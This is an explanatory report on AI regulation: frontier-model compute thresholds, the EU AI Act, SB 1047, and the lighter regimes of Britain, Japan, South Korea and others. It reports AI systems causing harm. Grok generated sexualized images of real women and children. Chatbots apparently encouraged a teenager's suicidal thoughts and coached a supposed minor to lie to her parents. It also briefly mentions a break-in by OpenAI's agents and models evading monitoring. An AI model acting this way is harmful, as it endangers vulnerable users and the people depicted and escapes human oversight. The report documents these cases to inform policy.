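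Sexual deepfakes require far less skill. In the first days of 2026, users of the social network X used its chatbot, Grok, to turn ordinary photographs of women and children into sexualized images, and regulators in several countries opened investigations. The United States had made it a crime in 2025 to publish intimate deepfakes without the subject's consent. Such a law punishes the person who posts the images, whereas the EU's new ban also applies to companies whose systems foreseeably produce them. There are no reliable figures on how common these images are.

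Chatbots can also harm the people who talk to them. At the 2023 hearing, Marcus described a suicide in which a chatbot seemed to have played a part, and another chatbot that coached a user posing as a 13-year-old girl on how to lie to her parents about a trip with a 31-year-old man. Companion apps have since gained tens of millions of users. Some studies find that heavy users are lonelier and socialize less, but lonely people may also be more likely to become heavy users.

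In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the maker of the companion app Character.AI, in a federal court in Florida. Her 14-year-old son had died by suicide after months of conversations with the app's chatbots. The company argued that the chatbots' words were protected speech. In May 2025 the judge declined to accept this argument at that early stage and allowed most of the case to continue. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the company was responsible. In August 2025 the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI in California, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denied responsibility and said the chatbot had repeatedly urged him to seek help.

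Such cases test whether ordinary liability law can deal with chatbots. Section 230, a US law, largely protects websites from liability for what their users post, but a chatbot's answer comes from the company's own product. Durbin noted at the hearing that Altman had agreed that Section 230 does not apply to generative AI. The parents must still prove that the product was defective and that the defect contributed to the death, which is difficult when a teenager also had other troubles. Even so, legislators could point to identifiable victims and recorded conversations in the lawsuits, which they could not do when arguing about extinction. Rules for companion chatbots, like those China adopted in 2026, respond to this kind of harm.

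### What the public wants

Most people favor AI regulation in polls. In a 2025 study by the University of Melbourne and KPMG of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, 70 percent thought AI regulation necessary, and only 43 percent thought existing laws adequate. Questions that state a tradeoff are more informative, because people can easily agree to "regulation" when no drawback is mentioned. In spring 2025, Gallup asked Americans to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI then developed more slowly, and developing AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules. Eighty percent chose to keep the rules, and 9 percent chose faster development.

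In Pew's report of April 2025, 58 percent of American adults and 56 percent of AI experts worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much. By 2026 more than 134,000 people had gone further and signed a statement, published by the Future of Life Institute in September 2025, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it. Because people chose whether to sign, the number of signatures doesn't measure general opinion.

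People can support regulation without trusting the regulators. In a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, a median of 53 percent of people trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37 percent for the United States and 27 percent for China.

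## 2023 to 2025: the first rules for the most capable models

Until 2023, AI rules dealt mostly with particular uses, such as hiring or policing. But a general-purpose model that can help someone build a weapon has that ability before anyone chooses a use for it, so governments began to place duties on developers of the most capable models. The United States started with voluntary pledges and an order requiring developers to report on their models, and the EU adopted binding rules. California's legislature passed a bill on the largest models, but the governor vetoed it.

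### The White House pledges and Executive Order 14110

On July 21, 2023, the White House announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies promised to test new models before release, partly with outside experts, for dangers such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. They also promised to protect a model's weights (its trained parameters) from theft, share information about risks, let outsiders report flaws and develop ways to mark AI-generated audio and images. Most of the promises applied only to models more powerful than GPT-4 and others already on the market. The commitments included no standard for adequate testing and no penalty for skipping it. Eight more companies joined in September.

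On October 30, 2023, President Joe Biden issued Executive Order 14110, which required some AI developers to report to the federal government. It relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president demand information from industry for national defense. A company using more than 10^26 operations to train a model had to report its training plans, how it protected the model's weights, and the results of its safety tests. The threshold was lower, at 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, because a small specialized model might help design a pathogen. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them.

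Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10^25 operations, so the main threshold was aimed at future models. The order did not require models to pass any test or give any agency the power to stop a release. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but had not finished it when President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

### The Seoul commitments and the testing institutes

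In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, as Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, notes in a call for better tests. Zhipu AI of China was among them. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025. The framework had to state which risks the company would consider intolerable, how it would test for them and what safeguards it would add. Each company also promised not to develop or release a model if safeguards could not keep a risk below the company's own threshold, a condition that the White House pledges had not contained.

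*Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes one kind of test, in which novices simulate the main steps in a biological attack. Some have the model's help and some don't, and the testers compare their success rates. If 10 of 100 novices succeed without the model and 25 of 100 succeed with it, the test shows an increase of 15 percentage points. Under the Seoul commitments, the company decides whether that increase is too much.

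Governments also began to test models themselves. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and the United States set up a similar institute within NIST, the federal standards laboratory. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the American institute access to major new models before and after release. The two institutes then jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The institutes could find dangers that a company had missed or chosen not to look for, but they needed the company's consent and could not block a release. In 2025 the British institute became the AI Security Institute, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

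### California's SB 1047

SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have made many of these promises enforceable. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million, and some large modifications of them. It was meant to prevent "critical harms", which included mass casualties from chemical, biological or nuclear weapons and at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

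Before training a covered model, a developer had to write a safety protocol, protect the model against theft and be able to shut down every copy under its control. It had to test the model before release and withhold it if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. From 2026 an independent auditor would check compliance every year. The developer had to report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours, and the bill protected employees who reported dangers. If a violation caused serious harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used for training, or 30 percent for a repeat violation.

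Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it. Critics argued that developers of open models would stop publishing them because they could not control how others used them. In August 2024, partly at Anthropic's request, legislators weakened the bill by dropping a proposed regulatory agency and most penalties for violations that had not yet caused harm. Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

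Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He gave two main reasons in his veto message. The first was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a "false sense of security", since smaller specialized models might prove just as dangerous. The second was that it applied strict standards even to basic functions, regardless of whether a model was used in a high-risk setting or for important decisions.

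The first reason is stronger now, because developers have since trained some very capable models with fewer than 10^26 operations. However, it supports a broader law, and the veto left the largest models without one. The second reason is weaker, because a person who wants to build a biological weapon can use an ordinary chatbot without involving an employer, bank or hospital. The following year Newsom signed SB 53, which kept the 10^26 threshold but focused on transparency.

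### The EU's duties for every general-purpose model

Parliament and the national governments negotiated the AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models in late 2023. France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead of legal duties, partly out of concern for young European developers such as Mistral AI. The final law kept the duties, which have applied since August 2, 2025.

The chapter is meant partly to help companies that build on someone else's model. The software firm behind the hiring tool cannot explain the tool's weaknesses if it knows nothing about the model inside it. The European Commission argues in its answers to common questions that such firms need a good understanding of the model to meet their own duties.

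Under the Commission's guidelines, a model generally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text, audio, images or video, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*. The European Commission's *Article 53* page lists four main duties for every provider:

- keep technical documentation on training, testing and evaluation results, and give it to the authorities on request;
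- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits;
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to respect copyright holders who have opted out of data mining;
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training.

A provider based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there, as Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) notes.

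Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties if the license lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model, and if they publish its weights and information on its architecture and use. They still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training data, because a model's weights do not show which books or websites it was trained on. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, so a model as large as the example model would not qualify.

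### Models with systemic risk

The Act defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread widely. The impact can come from the model's reach or from its effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

A model belongs in this class if it has "high impact capabilities". The law presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 operations, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page. A provider can try to rebut this presumption by arguing that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, but the argument must rest on the model's capabilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the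 threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists, based on criteria such as the model's size, training data, test results and number of users.

Providers of these models have four duties beyond those that apply to every provider, as listed on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* page. They must evaluate the model, which includes attacking it to find weaknesses, and they must assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model and the computers it runs on against theft and intrusion.

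The example model is subject to all of them. Each token takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) = 2.4 × 10^12 operations, so training passes 10^25 operations after about 4.2 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens. With 10,000 of the chips in the Commission's worked example, this happens on day 24 of 84. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*. A developer that has fixed the number of parameters and tokens knows this before training begins, so it cannot wait until day 24 to give notice.

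The developer then tests the model for dangerous abilities, adds safeguards and secures the weights. It documents the model for the AI Office, publishes its training summary and gives the software firm the information it needs for the hiring tool. If criminals steal the weights after release, or the chatbot contributes to a death, the developer may have to report a serious incident.

The software firm does not take over these duties just by adapting the model to read CVs. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that companies modifying a model become its providers only in exceptional cases. The Commission's guidelines suggest a threshold of one third of the original training compute, or 1.2 × 10^25 operations here. Further training on a billion tokens of CVs would take 2.4 × 10^21 operations, one five-thousandth of the threshold.

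### The Code of Practice

The requirement to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks" leaves open details such as how many tests a company must run or when it must stop a release. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on July 10, 2025, fills in such details. Independent experts wrote this voluntary code after consulting companies, researchers and civil society groups. The European Commission's page on the code describes three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters are for every provider, and the safety and security chapter is for providers of models with systemic risk.

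The safety and security chapter sets out a procedure for carrying out the Seoul promise. The provider writes a framework that defines levels of risk and the safeguards for each level. It must consider at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The provider then evaluates the model, decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and sends the AI Office a report explaining its decision. The deadline for a first incident report ranges from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health or property.

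| Companies | What they signed |
|---|---|
| Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and others | All three chapters |
| xAI, the developer of Grok | Safety and security only |
| Meta, Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek | None, as of January 2026 |

Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* reported 26 signatories to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in August 2025. The Commission's page now lists 21 for the whole code, plus xAI, which signed only part of it. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code restricted innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". Companies that refuse to sign are still bound by the law.

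Companies expected less scrutiny and smaller fines if they signed the code, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The US government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Companies did face pressure, since any that refused had to devise their own proof of compliance, but the duties themselves came from the Act.

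### Enforcement since August 2026

The European Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on August 2, 2026, a year after providers had to start complying. It can demand information, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and order a recall, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It can also fine a provider up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2, 2025, into compliance.

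Companies that build on a model can also complain to the European Commission about its provider. The Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) opened two days before the enforcement powers took effect. If the example model's developer refuses to explain the model's limits, the software firm can use this channel. The channel is only for providers of AI systems, so job applicants cannot use it.

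### The shared design

The five schemes have similar parts. A threshold determines which models are covered, and their developers write a plan for managing the risks, test the models and report what goes wrong. The schemes differ most in what happens to developers that do not comply.

| | White House pledges | Executive Order 14110 | Seoul commitments | SB 1047 (vetoed) | EU rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
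| Threshold | More powerful than the models of mid-2023 | 10^26 operations | Risk levels set by each company | 10^26 operations and $100 million | 10^25 operations or designation |
| Safety framework | Not required | Not required | Published | Published with redactions | Sent to the AI Office under the code |
| Tests | Before release | Results go to the government | Before release | Before release | Before and after release |
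| Incident reports | No fixed duty | No fixed duty | No fixed duty | Within 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Penalty | None | Minor, under the 1950 law | None | Up to 10% of training compute cost, 30% if repeated | Up to 3% of revenue or €15 million |
| Example model | Covered if more powerful than GPT-4 and its rivals | Not covered | Covered if the developer signed | Not covered | Covered |

The example model reaches only 36 percent of the 10^26 threshold, a gap far larger than the error the Commission allows. The developer would have to train the same model on almost 42 trillion tokens to reach it.

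It would also fall short of SB 1047's cost threshold. Training takes about 20 million chip-hours, which cost $40 million at an assumed $2 each. At that price, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $112 million and one of 10^25 costs $11 million. The choice between the two thresholds therefore affects which companies the law covers as well as which models.

### The case for compute thresholds and the case against them

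A developer can calculate training compute from its plans before the model exists, but nobody can test the model's abilities until it is at least partly trained. The compute figure is also hard to dispute because it comes from simple arithmetic. A high compute threshold exempts universities and most small companies from the rules.

Compute also predicts capability fairly well when training methods stay the same. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability scale. GPT-4 scored 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 scored 2.65. They described the relation between capability and compute as

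S = k × ln(F) + b

where S is the capability score, F is the number of training operations, k is the benefit of more compute and b is the quality of the training methods. From three families of Meta's Llama models, they estimated k at 0.168. Ten times as much compute therefore adds about 0.39 points, a little over a third of the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

But b rises as researchers find better methods. Ho and colleagues estimated that it rose by 0.297 a year among the leading models. If b rises by that amount, a developer can reach the same score with less compute, by a factor of

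exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6.

A year after the example model, a developer could match it with about 6 × 10^24 operations, which is below the EU's threshold. At the same rate, a capability that once needed 10^26 operations would need only 10^25 about 15 months later, so lowering a threshold tenfold makes up for little more than a year of progress.

The factor of six is very uncertain. Estimates for different Llama families ranged from no improvement to a fiftyfold reduction per year. The calculation also assumes that better methods help large and small models equally, an assumption Ho and colleagues lacked the data to test. At a rate near the middle of that range, a fixed threshold would still lose its meaning within a few years.

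Anthropic gave more direct evidence on December 4, 2026. Most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that set performance records, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The count includes the later stages of training, according to a company clarification reported in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). A commenter on that post pointed out that Anthropic's largest models could still exceed the threshold, since the statement covers only "most" models. A law with a 10^26 threshold might therefore cover the company's best model but miss others that are nearly as capable.

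Those later stages are a second problem. A developer first trains a model to predict text, then uses reinforcement learning, which rewards it for solving tasks. The EU counts the compute used in both stages, but an operation spent on reinforcement learning may add more capability than one spent on predicting text. In the first stage, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet did almost equally well at predicting text, yet they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than its o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best scores rose almost twice as fast after April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reinforcement learning. Models can also reason for longer before they answer, and a threshold for training does not count that computation.

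Anthropic supported SB 53's threshold of 10^26 as a starting point, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Its cofounder Sam McCandlish said that the higher threshold, used alone, had left the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents outside the rules. He also expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most rivals, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently.

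David Sacks, an investor whom Trump had chosen as an AI adviser, objected in October 2026 to a draft federal bill with a 10^25 threshold. He argued that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, including startups far from the frontier, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Many startups can afford an $11 million training run, and more will be able to as chip prices fall. A fixed threshold can therefore miss dangerous models that were trained efficiently and cover ordinary models that were trained inefficiently.

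The EU Act partly addresses this problem by letting the Commission change the threshold without a new law. The European Commission's *Recital 111* page says it should do so as algorithms and hardware improve. But better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, while cheaper hardware is a reason to raise it if the aim is to cover only the leading companies. As of July 2026, the threshold was still 10^25.

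### Alternatives to compute

The most obvious alternative is to test what a model can do. If the danger is that a model will help novices make a weapon, a test of that ability is more relevant than the number of operations. But somebody has to decide which models to test, and a developer that suspects a bad result has little reason to test for it. Open Philanthropy argued that capability tests were not on track to play the role policymakers expected. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), from the evaluation group METR, reports that the abilities most relevant to speeding up AI research are becoming harder to measure.

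Another possible measure is pretraining loss, which shows how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that companies agree on limits based partly on loss and cross them only after improving their ability to understand and monitor their models. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* but warned that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. A limit on loss alone could encourage companies to do more of that training, which carries its own risks. Kaplan wants independent evaluators to combine several measurements, including the finished model's abilities, its skill at evading monitoring and how much of the research AI does itself.

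A law could also apply to companies above a certain size or level of spending. Accountants can check these figures, and a company can't escape by training its models more efficiently or splitting the work among several smaller models. Such a law could also cover models that a company uses internally and never sells. But it would miss a small company with an efficient method, and it might cover a large retailer that builds no dangerous models. Counting only spending on computing for AI would exclude the retailer, but that spending grows too fast for a fixed threshold to work for long. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You of Epoch AI puts the company's spending at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. A threshold of $1 billion a year would have missed Anthropic in 2023, but at that quarter's rate the company spends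 $1 billion in about ten days.

Compute works better as a way to choose which models to examine than as a measure of danger. The EU Act uses it roughly this way, since a provider can contest the presumption and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold. But the Commission can identify efficient but dangerous models only if it finds out about them. A developer below the threshold must notify the Commission only if its model has high-impact capabilities, and the developer is usually the first to know whether it does.

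## 2023 to 2026: countries that chose guidance or light statutes

Several governments decided against a law like the EU's AI Act. Britain, Singapore and India left AI mainly to the laws and regulators they already had. Japan passed an AI law without fines, and South Korea passed one with small fines. Canada and Australia proposed stricter rules and then dropped them.

| Country | Main instrument | What it asks of companies | Maximum fine |
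|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Five principles, 2023 | Obey existing law, as regulators interpret it for AI | None of its own |
| Japan | AI Promotion Act, 2025 | Cooperate with government policy | None |
| Singapore | Model frameworks, since 2019 | Follow voluntary advice and tests | None |
| India | AI Governance Guidelines, 2025 | Follow voluntary principles | None |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 | Label AI output and manage the risks of some uses and models | 30 million won (about $20,000) |
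| Canada | Code for generative AI, 2023 | Sign voluntarily | None |
| Australia | Guidance for AI Adoption, 2025 | Follow six voluntary practices | None |

### Britain's five principles

The UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), a white paper published that March, proposed five principles for all fields. Macfarlanes' *What does a pro-innovation approach to AI mean for UK regulation?* lists them:

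- safety, security and robustness;
- appropriate transparency and explainability;
- fairness;
- accountability and governance;
- contestability and redress, meaning that people can challenge a harmful decision and have it put right.

The list resembles the OECD Principles, but the white paper also asked existing regulators to apply it by working out what the principles mean in their own fields. The medicines regulator does this for diagnostic software, the Financial Conduct Authority for credit scoring, and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) for personal data. Britain could therefore avoid the dispute over a legal definition of AI. The white paper described AI loosely, by its adaptivity and autonomy, and let regulators refine the description.

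The principles gave regulators no new powers. Parliament might later require regulators to consider them, but the government proposed no such law at the time, according to the law firm Wiggin. In February 2024 the government asked the main regulators to publish their plans for AI and set aside £10 million to build their expertise.

### The hiring tool in Britain

In a written answer to Parliament in January 2026, Kanishka Narayan, the minister responsible for AI, listed data protection, competition, equality and online safety laws among those that already apply to AI. Equality and data protection law matter most for the hiring tool.

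The Equality Act 2010 forbids employers to reject someone because of sex, race, disability or several other characteristics. It also forbids indirect discrimination, in which a neutral rule puts one group at a particular disadvantage and the employer cannot justify it. Suppose 400 men and 400 women apply for jobs, and the tool shortlists 80 men but only 40 women. A rejected woman can point to the difference, and the employer must then show that the ranking is a proportionate way of meeting a real need of the business. Her claim is normally against the employer, not the software firm. To bring it, she has to know the employer used the tool, and she needs figures that only the employer or the firm has.

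Data protection law requires the employer to tell applicants how it uses their data and to assess serious risks in advance. A 2025 statute relaxed the British version of the GDPR's Article 22. An employer may now let software alone reject applicants in most cases, if it tells them about the decision and lets them contest it and get a human review. Tighter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. These safeguards do not apply if a recruiter is meaningfully involved in each decision.

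The ICO has used its existing powers on such products. In 2024 it reported on audits of companies that sell AI recruitment tools. Some tools let recruiters filter out applicants with certain protected characteristics, and others guessed applicants' sex or ethnicity from their names. The ICO made almost 300 recommendations. But the software firm can sell its tool in Britain without the conformity assessment or registration that the EU's Act will require.

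Lord Holmes, a Conservative member of the House of Lords, complained in a debate on June 4, 2026, that young people were losing jobs to AI screening without knowing it (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) lists a lack of transparency and the difficulty of tracing the cause of a harm among the weaknesses of existing law. The committee's members, who come from both houses of Parliament, want people to know when AI plays a part in decisions about them.

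### The AI bill that did not come

After Labour won the 2024 UK election, the new government promised binding requirements for developers of the most powerful models in the King's Speech, which sets out each session's planned laws. It had not introduced a bill by the next King's Speech, in 2026, and that speech did not mention one.

Narayan said that autumn that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain, according to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026). John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, replied that this overstated the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the copyright owners, but no authority forbids the training. When Getty Images sued the image-generator company Stability AI in London, it dropped its claim about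 training because it had no evidence that the training had happened in Britain. Copyright law is therefore a weak safeguard against models that companies train abroad and offer to British users.

In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) promised on October 12 to "legislate wherever necessary". A week later the government proposed an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which tightens security rules for essential services such as hospitals and energy suppliers. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment is meant to help the government learn how AI-related security incidents happen and prevent repeats, and later regulations will set the details. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the amendment far more broadly, as a power to inspect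 AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. Its reach will depend largely on the later regulations.

A general AI bill remains distant in Britain. Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in 2026, told a parliamentary committee on November 30 that countries should first agree on common principles, and he gave no timetable for a British law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Within a week, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, said it was "not as easy" as passing a law to make the risks go away, according to Corbett's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (2026).

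*Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on November 18 by Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, identifies ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety. The government cannot demand access to a model before release, require developers to report incidents, or stop a release. The example model's developer could therefore launch its chatbot in Britain without showing anyone safety test results.

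### Japan's law without fines

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025, and it took full effect that September. Most of its duties fall on the government. The government had to set up an AI Strategy Headquarters, led by the prime minister and including every cabinet minister. It also had to adopt a national AI plan and write guidelines in line with international norms, and it did both in December 2025. If AI violates people's rights, the government must study the case and may advise the companies involved.

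The Act calls on companies to use AI actively in their business. It also legally requires them to cooperate with government measures, but sets no penalty for those that don't.

Japan's government left out fines because it thought existing law, including criminal, copyright and privacy law, could punish most serious misuse. It also worried more about slow adoption than about reckless use, and fear of penalties could have slowed adoption further. In a government survey published in 2024, only 9 percent of people in Japan had used generative AI, compared with 46 percent in the United States and 56 percent in China.

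Without fines, Japanese officials rely on persuasion. In January 2026, when users were making sexualized images of real people with Grok, the government asked X to improve its safeguards. Such requests work best on a company that values its reputation in Japan or fears a stricter law. A small foreign developer with no office there has little reason to comply.

### Singapore and India

Singapore has published a series of voluntary frameworks. The first, in 2019, advised companies on matters such as how much human involvement a decision needs. Later ones covered generative AI in 2024 and AI agents in January 2026. The government also released AI Verify, a set of software tests that companies can use to check their systems against similar principles. The software firm could use it to compare how the hiring tool treats men and women, then show employers the results as evidence of quality. Because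 the tests are voluntary, a careless seller can skip them. Singapore does pass binding rules for narrow problems, such as its 2024 ban on deepfakes of election candidates during campaigns.

India settled on a similar policy after withdrawing a stricter one. In March 2024 the government advised large platforms to get its permission before releasing untested AI models, then withdrew that requirement two weeks later after startups protested. Its AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025 contain seven principles, one of which is to favor innovation over restraint. They conclude that India does not need a separate AI law for now, and propose a national database of AI incidents and a group of officials to coordinate the ministries. But in February 2026 India amended its binding internet rules to require labels on realistic AI-generated media and to make platforms remove unlawful content within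 three hours of an official order.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's law falls between these approaches and the EU's. The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on January 22, 2026. Much of the law promotes the AI industry, but it also puts three kinds of duties on companies that develop AI or offer AI-based products.

The first duties apply to "high-impact" AI, which can significantly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights in listed fields such as health care, energy, transport, lending and hiring. The company must manage risks, explain results as far as technically possible, provide for human oversight and keep records. Hiring is on the list, but under official guidance it also matters whether a person makes the final decision, so the hiring tool might not count as high-impact if recruiters really make that decision. Under the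 EU's Act, adding a human reviewer does not by itself have that effect. An employer that only uses the tool counts as a user and does not have these duties.

Labeling duties apply to generative AI in general. A company must tell users in advance that a service uses it and mark the output as AI-generated. Deepfakes must carry a notice that viewers can clearly recognize.

Safety duties apply only to models trained with at least 10^26 operations that also meet further criteria, such as using the most advanced technology. Their developers must assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, monitor and respond to incidents, and report the results to the science ministry.

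The example model is below this threshold, so its developer has no safety duties in South Korea, although the EU would class the same model as a systemic risk. The developer must still tell users that the chatbot is AI and label its output. A foreign developer must also appoint a representative in South Korea once it passes any of several size thresholds, such as a million daily users there.

The maximum fine for failing to notify users, appoint a representative or obey a correction order is 30 million won, about 1/2,000 of what it would cost to train the example model. Bad publicity or the correction order itself would matter more to a large developer than the fine.

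The government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year and to investigate only serious cases, such as those involving deaths. It opened a help desk for companies, which needed the time to prepare. In a survey of 101 AI startups by the industry group Startup Alliance shortly before the law took effect, only 2 percent had a compliance system in place. Civil society groups objected that the law gives more protection to businesses that buy AI than to the people it is used to assess, such as patients and job applicants. Because of the grace period, the first year offers little evidence on either complaint. Fines can begin in late January 2027 unless the government extends the grace period.

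### Canada and Australia step back

Canada's government introduced its Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022, as part of a larger privacy bill. Companies responsible for high-impact systems would have had to reduce the risks of harm and biased results. The worst offenses would have carried fines of up to C$25 million or 5 percent of worldwide revenue. Critics objected that the bill did not define "high-impact" and that the same minister would both promote and police the AI industry. The bill lapsed in January 2025 when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau suspended Parliament. The next government appointed Canada's first AI minister, Evan Solomon, who said he would not bring the act back as a whole and wanted lighter rules.

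Provinces have filled part of the gap. Since January 2026, Ontario has required employers with at least 25 workers to disclose in public job advertisements whether they use AI to screen applicants. Lord Holmes complained that British applicants never learn this.

Australia's government proposed ten mandatory "guardrails" in September 2024 for high-risk uses of AI and general-purpose models. They included testing, human oversight, record-keeping and a way for people to challenge results. In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, recommended that the government pause the plan until it had checked existing laws for gaps. The National AI Plan of December 2025 left out the mandatory guardrails and relied on existing laws and regulators, with a new AI safety institute to advise the regulators.

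### Expert regulators and the gaps between them

A medicines regulator already knows how to weigh a missed tumor against a false alarm, which a new AI agency would have to learn. Existing law also applies immediately. British equality law already covers AI hiring tools, while the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems will not apply to them until December 2027. But EU countries also have discrimination and privacy laws, which the AI Act adds to, so the advantage of relying on existing law is smaller than the dates suggest.

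Lord Young, a Conservative, argued in the June debate that red tape favors rich companies with compliance departments. Guidance costs a startup less, but it can leave the startup unsure what a regulator will later consider fair.

The approach is weak where a problem crosses the boundaries between regulators. The ICO can examine how the hiring tool uses personal data, but the Equality and Human Rights Commission enforces discrimination law. No British regulator supervises the general-purpose model underneath a chatbot. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) therefore calls for a single AI regulator with enforcement powers. Lord Harper, another Conservative, opposed a single regulator and proposed a short law requiring existing ones to apply common principles. His plan would keep their expertise and make their work more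 consistent, but there would still be no regulator supervising the model itself.

Britain's AI Security Institute has the expertise to examine AI models but no legal right to access them. In the spring of 2026, it was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview for safety testing, according to Lord Tarassenko, an independent member of the Lords. Lord Young took the company's cooperation as proof that AI companies have a commercial reason to put safety first. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the institute that September.

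In October the US government reversed its request that American developers not share unreleased models with the institute, according to a Telegraph report summarized in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). On October 12 the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models. Britain's access had depended on decisions by a company and the US government.

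Narayan compared the institute to the factory inspectors Britain appointed in 1833 because earlier laws protecting child workers had failed for lack of enforcement. The comparison also supports the government's critics, since Parliament gave those inspectors the right to enter a mill without the owner's consent. Tarassenko wants to make the institute an independent statutory body so that a future government could not quickly close it. It would also need the power to compel developers to give it access.

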